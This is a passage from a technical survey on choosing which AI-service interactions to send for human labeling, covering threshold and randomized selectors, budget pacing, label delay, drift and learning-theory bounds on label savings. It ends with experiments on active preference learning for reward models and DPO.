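If the threshold ends the day 0.3 higher than it started, the service requests 503 labels instead of 1,140. The equation holds for any sequence of scores. A larger step keeps the number of labels closer to plan but makes the threshold fluctuate more, so whether an interaction gets a label depends partly on how recently the service last requested one.

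Labeling at a steady rate isn't always desirable. If a new kind of failure causes a burst of high scores one afternoon, the threshold rises and most of the burst goes unlabeled, even though those interactions may be the ones most worth reading. Developers could reserve part of the labeling budget for such days.

Neither kind of threshold helps with confident errors like the one interaction C might contain, because an interaction that scores below the threshold has no chance of getting a label.

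### Randomized queries

A randomized selector turns the score into a selection probability and then, in effect, tosses a weighted coin. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni (2006), in *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification*, analyzed a rule of this kind for a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. For an input x, the classifier computes the weighted sum w·x, which they call the margin. Its sign is the prediction, and its size shows how firm the prediction is. (This is a different quantity from the gap between the two highest probabilities, which also goes by the name of margin.) Their algorithm handles each input in three steps:

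1. Compute the margin and predict the class from its sign.
2. Query the label with probability b/(b + |margin|), where b is a positive number that the developers choose.
3. If the label shows that the prediction was wrong, add yx to the weights w, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the true class. Otherwise, leave the weights alone.

Without the second step, this is the Perceptron, a learning algorithm from the 1950s that receives every label. With b = 1, a margin of 0.1 gives a selection probability of 1/1.1 = 0.91, and a margin of 3 gives 1/4 = 0.25. In a reward model, the difference between two rewards serves as the margin. Interaction C's prediction of 95% corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.9, so this rule would give it a 25% chance of being labeled.

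The formula comes from the proof that the algorithm makes few mistakes. In that proof, each mistake that gets a label adds at least b + |margin| to a running total, and the total has an upper limit that depends on how well a single fixed classifier can fit the data. A mistake gets a label with probability b/(b + |margin|), so its expected contribution is

$$\frac{b}{b + |\text{margin}|} \times \big(b + |\text{margin}|\big) = b$$

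Every mistake therefore adds at least b on average, however confident the prediction was. The selector labels confident mistakes less often, but each one it labels adds more. Dividing the limit by b gives a bound on the expected number of mistakes, including unlabeled ones. With the best choice of b, this bound is the same as for the ordinary Perceptron.

The result holds for any sequence of inputs, so it doesn't assume that future traffic will resemble past traffic. However, it compares the algorithm with a single fixed classifier, which is a weak standard if the right answers change over time. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not the number of labels, and choosing the best b requires knowing facts about the whole sequence in advance.

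Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tested the rule on 40,000 Reuters news stories, treating each of the 50 most common topics as a separate yes-or-no task. With b = 1, the selector queried 60% of the labels. They also compared the margin rule with querying at a constant rate, testing seven rates between 29% and 72%. The margin rule was clearly better, though its lead shrank as the rate rose.

The underlying classifier made a bigger difference. To reach the same target accuracy, the Perceptron needed about 60% of the labels, while a version that also tracks correlations between inputs needed about 9%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had no clear explanation for the difference. A third version, which adjusted b automatically, needed about 74%, and they concluded that its practical use was fairly limited.

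Randomizing gives every interaction a known, nonzero probability of being selected. A confidently wrong prediction can therefore still get a label, and developers can later use the probabilities to weight the sample and correct for how they selected it.

The drawback is that many labels go to confident predictions. Suppose that 99,000 of the imaginary service's interactions have a margin of 3 and the other 1,000 have a margin of 0.1. With b ≈ 0.012, which keeps the total within 500 labels a day, about 393 labels go to the confident group. Squaring the margin in the formula and readjusting b reduces this to about 80 and leaves 420 for the borderline group. However, the proof doesn't apply to the squared version, and each confident error becomes about one-fifth as likely to be labeled.

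### A complete selector

The procedure below combines a score, budget pacing and a random floor for the imaginary service. It assumes each interaction contains two responses to compare. The settings are illustrative, and developers would have to test them on their own traffic.

1. **Score.** Compute the difference m between the rewards of the two responses.
2. **Selection probability.** Set π = 0.001 + 0.999 × b/(b + m²). The 0.001 is the random floor, which every interaction gets whatever its score.
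3. **Decision.** Draw a random number between 0 and 1, and query the label if the number is below π. Save π and the version of the model along with the interaction.
4. **Pacing.** Multiply b by e^(−0.1(q − 0.005)), where q is 1 after a query and 0 otherwise. Each query lowers b by about 10%, and each skipped interaction raises it by 0.05%.
5. **Update.** Add labels to the training data as they arrive. After each retraining, score a sample of recent interactions with the new model and reset b so that π averages 0.5%.

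The floor uses about 100 of the 500 daily labels. If a failure occurs 200 times a day and the model is always confident about it, the floor alone provides a label for that failure about once every five days, compared with once a day under random labeling. A higher floor would shorten the wait but leave fewer labels for high-scoring interactions.

The pacing step works like the adaptive threshold. If b ends the day at half its starting value, the service buys about 507 labels. A small overrun like this is better than a hard stop at 500, which would give every later interaction that day a selection probability of zero.

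### Choosing from an hour or a day of traffic

Cacciarelli and Kulahci use the term "best-out-of-window sampling" for picking the best interactions from stored traffic. The window doesn't need to be long. If the imaginary service used hourly windows, it could query about 21 interactions from each. When the day's 500 highest-scoring interactions arrive at random times, some hours contain more than 21 of them and others fewer, but the hourly choices would still include about 91% of the 500. They would miss more if the interesting traffic arrived all at once. A full-day window avoids this but adds a delay of up to a day.

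A window can also have a random floor. The selector might take the 400 highest-scoring interactions and then draw 100 at random from the rest, giving each remaining interaction about a 0.1% chance of selection.

Sabato and Hess (2018), in *Interactive Algorithms*, worked out how many interactions a selector without storage must see on a stream to imitate a pool method exactly. The imitation is exact if the selected examples and their labels follow the same probability distribution under both methods. The pool method picks q examples from a pool of m, and all examples come independently from one unchanging source.

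For pool methods in general, the answer can grow exponentially with q. The imitation algorithm that Sabato and Hess propose has a guaranteed average of at most

$$m^2 \left(\frac{e\,m}{q-1}\right)^{q-1}$$

interactions. For choosing just five examples from a pool of 100, this is about 200 billion. It is only an upper bound, but they also prove that some pool methods require exponential growth.

Most practical methods score each example and take the highest, and these methods are much easier to imitate. Sabato and Hess imitate them by solving the secretary problem repeatedly. The selector skips the first 37% of m interactions, records their highest score and queries the next interaction that beats it. It then scores the rest of the m interactions. If one of them scores higher than the queried interaction, or if the selector never made a query, it starts again with new interactions. Each attempt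 succeeds about 37% of the time, so each choice takes e ≈ 2.7 attempts on average.

All q choices together take about e × q × m interactions. By the paper's general formula, they also use about 1.7 labels for every label kept (its text gives the looser figure of 2.7). The selector could avoid wasting labels by querying only the last of the m interactions, and only if it has the highest score, but it would then need about q × m² interactions.

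The imaginary service would need about 136 million interactions, or 3.7 years of traffic, to imitate a method that picks 500 interactions from a pool of 100,000. If it stored one day's interactions instead, it could run the pool method on them that night.

This comparison overstates the disadvantage of streams, because a selector can choose equally useful examples to label without making exactly the same choices as a pool method. *Streaming Active Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents VeSSAL, an algorithm that makes a final decision about whether to label each example as it arrives. It performed roughly as well as leading pool methods, even on fixed datasets where those methods could look at every example before choosing. On a standard set of small photographs, VeSSAL's computing time stayed about the same as the number of labels per round grew, while the pool methods' computing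 time rose faster than the number of labels. VeSSAL assumes that the possible labels are known in advance, which works for choosing between two responses but not for discovering new categories of failure.

### Late labels and near-duplicates

The rules so far ignore how long labeling takes. Suppose a thousand requests a day about the new tax form get high scores. If each label takes six hours, about 250 of these requests arrive before the first label comes back. The selector can use half the day's labeling budget on them, although the first few labels would probably have been enough.

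Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer (2022), in *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, propose predicting the missing labels. For each example waiting for its label, their method takes a vote among the three nearest labeled examples, giving more weight to recent ones. It then updates the classifier with both the real and the predicted labels before it scores the next arrival, so once one tax-form request has a predicted label, similar requests score lower.

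They tested the method on nine data streams, with average delays of up to 300 arrivals. Longer delays reduced accuracy. Their method consistently beat the best earlier one, even when they gave the earlier method the correct average delay. When they gave it the wrong delay, its accuracy fell by a further 0.87% on average. On three of the streams, their method labeled only 25% of the examples and came close to the accuracy reached by labeling all of them. These streams were small, with between about 1,500 and 18,000 examples, and none contained conversations.

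Predicted labels are riskier if they stay in the training data permanently. Kozal and Woźniak tested this with three equally common classes, one easier to learn than the others. As the model added its own confident predictions to the training set, the easy class grew from a third of the data to about 40%. In a second test, a class that started out rare became rarer still. A service with only 200 bad interactions in 100,000 could miss them for the same reason. A simpler precaution is to skip any interaction that closely resembles one already waiting for a label, while keeping the random floor.

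Even when traffic is stored before selection, the top candidates can be near-duplicates. The 500 highest-scoring interactions of the day may include 300 tax-form requests. Cacciarelli and Kulahci note that querying one example at a time and updating the scores after each label avoids this redundancy, but retraining a large neural network after every label takes too much computing. A selector that collects interactions in windows can instead compare the candidates in each window and keep only a few from each group of similar ones.

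### Drift and retraining

Traffic also changes in ways that nobody can predict when setting a threshold. Cacciarelli and Kulahci point out that this change, called drift, can alter the scale of the scores. Pacing keeps the number of labels on target, but the model may need more than usual while it learns the new kinds of requests.

Castellani and colleagues tested a budget that responds to drift. When their system detects a change, it raises the query rate to four times the normal level, then cuts it to half the normal level until the total number of queries is back on plan. Accuracy was considerably higher than when the same number of queries was made at a steady rate. With their settings, the high rate lasts for one seventh of the adjustment period. If the imaginary service spread this over a week, it would buy 2,000 labels on the first day and 250 on each of the next six. Staffing is the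 obstacle for a real service, because 2,000 labels at five minutes each are a day's work for about 21 people instead of the usual five.

The method also depends on detecting the drift early enough. One way is to track the model's error rate on labeled examples. On a synthetic stream of 4,000 examples, this worked well only when the selector queried more than 25% of the labels and they arrived within 200 examples. Otherwise the detector missed the change or flagged it only after the model had recovered. (The imaginary service labels a far smaller share of its traffic but collects many more labels in total, so the 25% figure may not apply to it.) Castellani and colleagues therefore switched to a detector that uses only the inputs and needs no labels. Such a detector will miss a change in the correct answers if the requests stay the same, as might happen after a new law takes effect.

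Retraining can change how often the selector requests labels, even when traffic is stable. In the Reuters experiment, margins tended to grow as the classifier learned, so the query rate fell although b stayed the same. A retrained model may also produce margins on a different scale. If retraining doubles a linear classifier's weights, its predictions stay the same, but a margin of 3 becomes 6, and with b = 1 the selection probability drops from 25% to 14%.

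Developers can reduce the disruption by scoring recent traffic with the new model before it goes live. If they set a threshold from 10,000 stored interactions, the top 0.5% contains only 50 of them, so the query rate will typically be about 14% above or below its target. Pacing can correct this error.

Queries that the old model chose may still be waiting for a labeler when the new model replaces it. Canceling those that the new model scores as uninformative reduces labeling, but it also changes the selection probabilities, so the ones recorded at query time are no longer correct.

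## How many labels can theory promise to save?

Learning theory measures savings by *label complexity*, the number of labels a method needs to reach a given accuracy. In the best case, a selector needs a tiny fraction of the labels that random selection would. Label noise removes most of this advantage unless the noise follows a favorable pattern.

### A cutoff on a line

Suppose an agent makes purchases, and its developers want to learn the amount above which it should have asked the user first. Each interaction is represented by a single number, the purchase amount, and these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label is 1 above an unknown cutoff and 0 below it. Without noise, the cutoff must lie between the largest amount labeled 0 and the smallest amount labeled 1. Let ε be the error, the share of interactions that the learned cutoff mislabels.

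Random labeling narrows this interval slowly, because most labels fall outside it, where they could already be predicted. To be 95% sure that every cutoff left in the interval has an error below 0.001, the developers need about 3,700 random labels. Binary search needs ten, because labeling the midpoint halves the interval each time, and 1/2¹⁰ is just under 0.001. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states that reaching an error of ε takes at least on the order of 1/ε labels with random labeling and log(1/ε) with binary search. For an error of one in a million, random labeling needs about 3.7 million labels and binary search needs 20.

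On a stream, the selector can't choose the midpoint, but it can query every amount that lands inside the interval and skip the rest. An amount lands inside only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier amount on the same side. If the cutoff is in the middle, this happens about 16 times in the first 3,700 interactions. From those 16 labels, the developers learn exactly what they would from labeling all 3,700.

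The selector saves labels but still has to see the 3,700 interactions. It could use only about ten labels if it waited for amounts in the middle tenth of the interval, but the wait doubles each time the interval halves, so it would have to see about 10,000 interactions. Theorists often ignore how many interactions a method has to see. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, assume an inexhaustible supply of unlabeled examples and expect their own methods to use a very large number of them. Their bounds on the number of labels needed also apply to streams.

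### When the uncertain region shrinks slowly

The interval around the cutoff is an example of a *disagreement region*, which is the region of uncertainty that Atlas and colleagues described in 1990. For any set V of classifiers, it is

$$\mathrm{DIS}(V) = \{x : f(x) \neq g(x) \text{ for some } f, g \in V\}$$

How much a selector saves depends on how fast this region shrinks as the classifiers improve. Let h* be the best classifier, and let B(h*, r) contain every classifier that disagrees with h* on at most a share r of inputs. The *disagreement coefficient* compares the size of the disagreement region with r:

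$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r \ge \varepsilon} \frac{P\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big)}{r}$$

For the cutoff, B(h*, r) contains the cutoffs within distance r of h* on either side. Their disagreement region has width 2r, so θ = 2.

Intervals behave very differently. Suppose the agent should have asked only about amounts within one short range, 0.001 wide, somewhere on the line. Two such ranges in different places disagree on very few inputs, but all the possible ranges together cover the whole line. The disagreement region therefore stays close to 100% of inputs even when r is tiny, and θ grows like 1/ε. The range could be in any of 1,000 separate places, and a label of 0 rules out little more than the place it came from. A perfect search takes about 500 labels to find the range, compared with about 1,000 for random labeling. Hanneke and Yang credit Sanjoy Dasgupta with discovering this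 contrast in 2005, and say that most interesting classes of classifier behave like intervals in the worst case.

A short calculation shows how θ enters the label count. Suppose the remaining classifiers all have errors of at most r. Halving this error takes about d/r random labels, where d measures how flexible the classifiers are. (Formally, d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible combination.) The selector only has to buy the labels inside the disagreement region, which covers a share of at most θr. Each halving therefore costs about θr × d/r = θd labels, and it takes log₂(1/ε) halvings to get from an error near 1 to ε:

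$$\text{labels} \approx \theta\, d\, \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

The full bound in *Beyond Disagreement-based Agnostic Active Learning* (2014) has further logarithmic factors. If θ is 2, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If θ is 1/ε, it is at least d/ε, and active learning no longer saves labels.

Linear classifiers fall between these extremes. *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) gives their disagreement coefficient, θ, as about √d when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. Better algorithms avoid this factor by querying only part of the disagreement region. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) puts the best achievable label complexity on a stream at about d log(1/ε). Real conversations aren't spread evenly over a sphere, though, and θ is hard to estimate for a large neural network.

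### What noise takes away

With noisy labels, even the best classifier makes mistakes. Let ν be its error rate, and let ε now be the excess over ν, so the target is a total error of ν + ε. Random labeling reaches it with about dν/ε² labels. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved that for some distributions of inputs and labels, every active method needs at least on the order of

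$$\frac{d\,\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels. The result holds when ν is at most 0.25 and at least twice ε. Dividing one rate by the other gives

$$\frac{d\nu/\varepsilon^2}{d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{\nu}$$

Theory can guarantee at most a 1/ν-fold saving in labels for every distribution, up to constants, where ν is the error rate of the best classifier. Ignoring those constants, the saving is 100-fold if ν is 1%, 20-fold if it is 5%, and only 4-fold if it is 25%.

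The proof uses an example chosen to be difficult. One common input always has the same label. The remaining inputs have nearly random labels, and the learner must find the more likely label for most of these inputs. With ν = 0.25 and ε = 0.01, the noisy inputs make up 54% of the traffic, and their labels split about 53.7% to 46.3%. Finding the more likely label for one noisy input takes on the order of 700 labels, however the learner chooses them. A selector can only skip the common input, which saves 46% of the labels. This saving is smaller than the factor of four in the formula, which ignores constants.

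The same bound limits how little of a stream a selector can label and still learn as much as it would from labeling everything. A learner with labels for all T interactions reaches an excess error of about √(dν/T). Substituting this for ε in the lower bound gives νT labels, so the selector may have to label a share ν of the stream. The imaginary service labels 0.5% of its interactions. In the worst case, this matches full labeling only if ν, the best model's error rate, is about 0.5% or less, again up to constants.

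Noise matters less early in training. The upper bounds contain one term that grows like ν²/ε² and another that grows like a power of log(1/ε). While ε is larger than ν, the logarithmic term dominates, and the learner needs almost as few labels as it would without noise. With ν = 0.01, this lasts until the total error (ν + ε) falls to about 2%. With ν = 0.25, it ends at a total error of 50%, which is no better than random guessing. Preference learning with labels that noisy therefore gains little from the exponential phase.

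For developers who only want an error rate within some constant multiple of ν, *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) gives an algorithm that needs at most about log|H| times as many labels as the best possible method. Here |H| is the number of candidate classifiers, and for 1,000 candidates the logarithm is about 7. The paper also shows that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm that does it.

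Until recently, theorists couldn't guarantee a saving by a factor proportional to 1/ν for every class of classifier. Their upper bounds multiplied dν²/ε² by an extra factor such as θ, and with ν = 0.25, a factor of 4 was enough to cancel the saving. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) removed this factor from the leading term, so every class now has that guarantee at high accuracy. The guaranteed saving is still small when labels are very noisy.

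### Noise that allows larger savings

The lower bound relies on inputs whose labels are nearly random. Larger savings are possible if such inputs are absent or rare. Under *bounded noise*, also called Massart noise, there is some h > 0 such that every input x satisfies

$$|2P(y = 1 \mid x) - 1| \ge h$$

Suppose labelers judge purchases incorrectly 25% of the time, whatever the amount, so that h = 0.5. Binary search still works if 23 labelers judge each midpoint independently and the majority decides. This takes 230 labels for ten midpoints, and all ten majorities are correct with a probability of at least 95%. Random labeling still needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. The best classifier's error rate is also 25%, but the saving isn't limited to a factor of about four, because amounts near the cutoff are no harder to judge than others. For problems with several possible labels, *Active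 Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) shows that the number of labels grows like θ log n over n interactions under bounded noise, but that the algorithm may need a number proportional to n without such assumptions.

Preference comparisons generally break this condition. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, h = 0.5 requires every pair of rewards to differ by at least 1.1 points, but real traffic contains near-ties. If people prefer one response over another 51% of the time, identifying the preferred one with 95% confidence takes about 6,800 labels, and careful selection can't reduce that number.

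A weaker condition allows near-ties but limits how common they are. In the cutoff problem, the noise might fade with distance from the cutoff c, so that P(y = 1) differs from 50% by an amount proportional to |x − c|^(κ−1). A larger κ means more inputs near the cutoff have almost random labels. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) gives the known rates for this problem. The table applies these rates to ε = 0.001, ignoring constants.

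| κ | Random labels | Chosen labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 100-fold |
| 2 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 32-fold |
| 3 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold |

The Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to κ = 2. Near a tie, each extra 0.1 points of reward moves the preference by about 2.5 percentage points. The 32-fold saving in the table is for a problem with one unknown number, but a reward model has many. Hanneke and Yang prove a more general but vaguer result for this kind of noise. For any class with a finite VC dimension, the best active method eventually needs fewer labels than random labeling. Their method estimates how noisy each label is so that it doesn't use too many queries on near-ties.

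Even with reliable labels, an active learner may need on the order of 1/ε² labels, as random labeling does, when none of the candidate classifiers is correct. Matti Kääriäinen showed this in 2006, as Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) recount in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*. Suppose two reward models disagree on a vast range of topics, and the first is right on 51% of them and the second on 49%. If nothing about a topic indicates which model is right, choosing between the models takes many labels, just as predicting a close election takes a large poll. A reward model that can't represent what labelers want could face the same difficulty.

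Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy solve this by letting the classifier abstain. An assistant could do so by passing the question to a person, for example. A random guess between two labels is wrong half the time, so it counts as 0.5 mistakes on average. If abstaining counts as slightly less, say 0.49, the learner can abstain on a near-tie without finding out which label is more likely. For cutoffs, the number of labels then grows only like log²(1/ε), whatever the noise. But the bound is also proportional to 1/p², where p is the difference between 0.5 and the penalty for abstaining. At a penalty of 0.49, that factor is 10,000. At 0.4, it is 100, but abstaining has to be worth more to the developers.

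*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) describes a method that abstains only where the labels really are close to a coin toss. This avoids "noise-seeking" behavior, the paper's term for wasting labels on aleatoric uncertainty.

### Arbitrary sequences

The guarantees so far assume that interactions arrive at random from an unchanging source. Castro and colleagues drop this assumption and let inputs and labels come in any order, even one chosen by an opponent. Their learner follows N *experts*, which are simply prediction rules (225 different cutoffs, for example). Its *regret* is the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best expert. All experts start with equal weight, and the learner handles each interaction in four steps:

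1. Find x, the weighted share of experts that predict 1.
2. Predict 1 with probability x.
3. Query the label with probability q = min(4x(1 − x) + η/3, 1), where η is a small learning rate.
4. If the label arrives, multiply the weight of every expert that was wrong by e^(−η/q).

The selection probability q is close to 1 when the experts are evenly split. It is about 0.36 when 90% of the weight is on one side and about 0.04 at 99%, plus η/3 in each case, so every interaction has at least an η/3 chance of being labeled. Dividing by q in the last step corrects for the labels the learner didn't request, because an expert that is wrong gets a penalty of η/q with probability q, which makes its expected penalty η whatever the value of q.

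The formula 4x(1 − x) comes from the standard proof for a learner that buys every label. That proof allows each interaction to add η/8 to the regret bound. If the learner queries with probability q and η is small, an interaction adds about x(1 − x)η/(2q). The smallest q that stays within the allowance satisfies

$$\frac{x(1-x)\,\eta}{2q} = \frac{\eta}{8}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = 4x(1-x)$$

The expected regret over n interactions therefore has the same upper limit as it would with every label:

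$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}$$

The best choice of η is √(8 ln N/n). With 225 experts and 50,000 interactions, η is about 0.03, the floor is about 1%, and the learner on average makes at most about 370 more mistakes than the best expert.

The number of labels needed depends on the sequence. In the benign case, one expert's expected error rate is at least Δ lower than every other expert's on every interaction. The learner needs about 1/(ηΔ²) interactions to find that expert and may query most of those interactions. After that, the experts' weighted votes nearly always agree and q stays close to its floor, which adds about ηn labels. η shrinks like 1/√n, so the total is about √n/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. A stream 100 times as long therefore needs about 10 times as many labels.

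The constants in the paper's bound on the number of labels are too large for planning a labeling budget. With 225 experts and Δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds the number of interactions until the stream reaches about 140 million, which is almost four years of traffic for the imaginary service.

The method did much better in simulation. Castro and colleagues ran it on the noisy cutoff problem with 50,000 interactions and 225 experts, repeating each run 500 times. The learner requested far fewer labels than one that requests every label, especially at κ = 1.5, and its regret was only slightly higher. Regret fell with the number of labels at about the best rate known for active learning. At κ = 2, even the best expert was wrong 37.5% of the time, and neighboring experts' error rates differed by only about 0.00001, so the theorem gives no useful bound there. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that their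 theory doesn't explain how well the method did.

On the hardest sequences, no method can save much. Castro and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, which says that a learner with m labels can be forced into a regret of at least

$$c\,n\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N-1)}{m}}$$

for some constant c. Optimal regret grows like √n, and keeping to that rate requires m to grow in proportion to n. If the learner labels only 1 interaction in 200, the lower bound is √200 ≈ 14 times higher than with every label. The best strategy for such sequences is to toss a coin for each query and ignore the predictions altogether.

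### Difficult inputs with consistent labels

That worst case lets an opponent choose the labels as well as the inputs. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) lets the opponent choose only the inputs. The labels can be noisy, but their probabilities come from one fixed model in a known class. This is closer to the situation of an assistant whose users can ask for anything while its labelers keep to the same standards.

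The SAGE algorithm keeps every model whose predictions on the queried inputs are close to the predictions SAGE made when it queried them. For a new input, it measures the largest difference between its current prediction and that of any remaining model. It queries the label if its margin, here the gap between its two highest label probabilities, is small compared with that difference. Otherwise, the remaining models agree on the best label. The true model is among them with high probability, so SAGE can safely skip the query.

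Up to logarithms and constants, the number of queries over T interactions is at most

$$T_\varepsilon + \frac{R \cdot E}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for any ε. T_ε counts the interactions where the true model's own margin is at most ε. R is the regret of the procedure that fits the model, roughly the logarithm of the number of models if the class is finite. E is the *eluder dimension*. If the class is finite and no interaction is a near-tie, the bound hardly grows with the length of the stream, even though an opponent chooses every input.

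The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some model closely matches the truth on all the earlier inputs but differs noticeably from it on the current one. Suppose there are 1,000 evenly spaced cutoffs and the lowest is correct. If amounts arrive at random, a selector that queries whenever the remaining cutoffs disagree needs fewer than ten labels on average. If an opponent sends the amounts in descending order, each label rules out only one cutoff, and the selector needs about 1,000 labels.

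For linear models with d features, R is about d log T and E is about d. With a margin of at least 0.5 and 100,000 interactions, the bound is about 4,600 labels for 10 features, leaving out constants. For 100 features it is 460,000, more than there are interactions. The final layer of a large reward model has thousands of features, so this bound guarantees no savings in labels on a day's traffic. If inputs arrive at random from a fixed source, a better bound replaces E with a version of the disagreement coefficient that is never larger than E.

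Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound based on the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of inputs where, for each input, some model gives a wrong answer on that input but nearly matches the truth on all the others. A label for one of these inputs gives no information about the rest, so the learner has to check each of them. In one of their examples, a learner that makes fewer than √T queries over T interactions has a regret of at least √T on some sequence. For 100,000 interactions, √T is about 316.

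The star number is often about as large as the eluder dimension, but it is 2 for the cutoff problem, because only the nearest input on each side of the cutoff can matter independently. The 1,000 queries therefore reflect a weakness of querying at every disagreement, and a better selector might need far fewer. No selector could save labels this way on a thousand unrelated failures, because a label for one failure gives no information about another.

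Active learning can also save labels when people change their inputs to get a better result, as applicants for jobs or loans might. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions about the data, linear classifiers can still be learned in this setting with exponentially fewer labels. Attackers who try to mislead the selector itself may not fit those assumptions. Sekhari and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover changes in the correct answers.

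## Does choosing what to compare beat choosing at random?

Researchers test selection on real preference data by comparing it with a *random baseline*, which uses the same labeling budget on comparisons drawn uniformly at random. Selection has helped small language models that had only a few hundred labels. It made no measurable difference for reward models of text summaries, and in the broadest recent test, random sampling did better more often than not.

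The selectors in these experiments choose among prompts or pairs of responses that a model produced without any selection. Most labels come from stored datasets or another AI model, because hiring people to label the data for every repetition of an experiment would cost too much.

### Querying where an ensemble disagrees

In an early study in 2017, Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble to choose comparisons in Atari games and simulated robot tasks. By Gleave and Irving's count, this reduced the need for labels in about three quarters of the tasks, though the benefit varied a lot between them. The reward models had no pretraining.

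Gleave and Irving tried a similar method on text, using a reward model with 417 million parameters. Their data consisted of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and the selector could reveal the labels of 4,096 of them. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and took the one with the highest score. They tested uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and *Thompson sampling*, which uses the reward predicted by one ensemble member, picked at random each time.

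Over five training runs, none of the three produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection. But the test could have missed a small gain. Even with all 92,858 labels, the same reward model agreed with labelers on only 61.8% of new comparisons, give or take 3 points, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing 1 comparison in 16 is also much less selective than labeling 1 interaction in 200, as the imaginary service does.

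They then checked whether the uncertainty estimates were at fault. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they knew exactly how random each label was. They trained ensembles on artificial labels drawn from this model and compared each ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, variance accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36² ≈ 0.13).

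### Querying where the model is confident

Later experiments mostly do without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model itself on comparisons. It treats the change in a response's probability since the start of training as the response's reward:

$$\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, p₀ the model before training, p_θ the current model and β a constant. With β = 0.2, a response that training has made 150 times as probable has a reward of about 1. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two responses' rewards into a predicted preference, as it does for an ordinary reward model.

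In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) request labels for the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. This is the opposite of uncertainty sampling, and it would favor interaction C, the confident prediction on a familiar input that would not be picked under any of the usual scores. They argue that a label changes the model most when it contradicts a confident prediction. The rule therefore depends on confident predictions often being wrong, which they expect early in training.

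They tested the rule on two tasks. A GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters learned to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts. In each round, the model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 review prompts or 2,048 Reddit posts. GPT-4 labeled the 128 pairs with the largest difference, and the researchers retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. They also tested a selector that chose prompts by the entropy of the model's responses.

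The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response, averaged over nine runs. GPT-4 compared the reviews with the untrained model's reviews, and the summaries with summaries written by people.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% |
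| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% |

The rule couldn't help with the first 128 labels because p_θ equals p₀ before training, so every reward is zero and all pairs tie. On reviews, its lead over random selection peaked at 6 points with 256 labels and shrank to 2 points with 768. With 512 labels it did nearly as well as random selection did with 768, so it needed a little under a third fewer labels for the same result. Choosing by entropy alone worked about as well as choosing at random. Filtering prompts by entropy before picking the pairs with the largest differences raised the final result on reviews to 92%, but it didn't consistently help with summaries.

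Muldrew and colleagues also found that, as intended, the rule had picked many pairs on which the model's predictions were confident but wrong, whereas random selection gave a fairly even spread of predictions.

*CoAct* (2026) includes this rule as a baseline but wrongly describes it as choosing the pairs with the lowest certainty, which is ordinary uncertainty sampling. A poor result for that baseline would not be evidence against the original rule.

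### Querying below a threshold

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, come closest to a rule for live traffic, since each pair gets a decision when it arrives. They first analyze an idealized version in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one response at random and a second whose reward could plausibly be the highest.
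2. Let v be the difference between the two responses' features, and compute the uncertainty $u = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$.
3. If u is at most a threshold Γ, skip the query and leave the model alone.
4. Otherwise, draw the second response again from the current model, query the label, add vvᵀ to the matrix Σ for the new pair, and update the model.

The matrix Σ records the directions in which the algorithm already has labels, so a comparison scores lower if it resembles earlier ones. If there is only one feature, its difference is always 1 and Σ starts at 1, the uncertainty after n labels is 1/√(1 + n). If Γ is 0.1, the algorithm stops requesting labels after 99, however long the stream runs.

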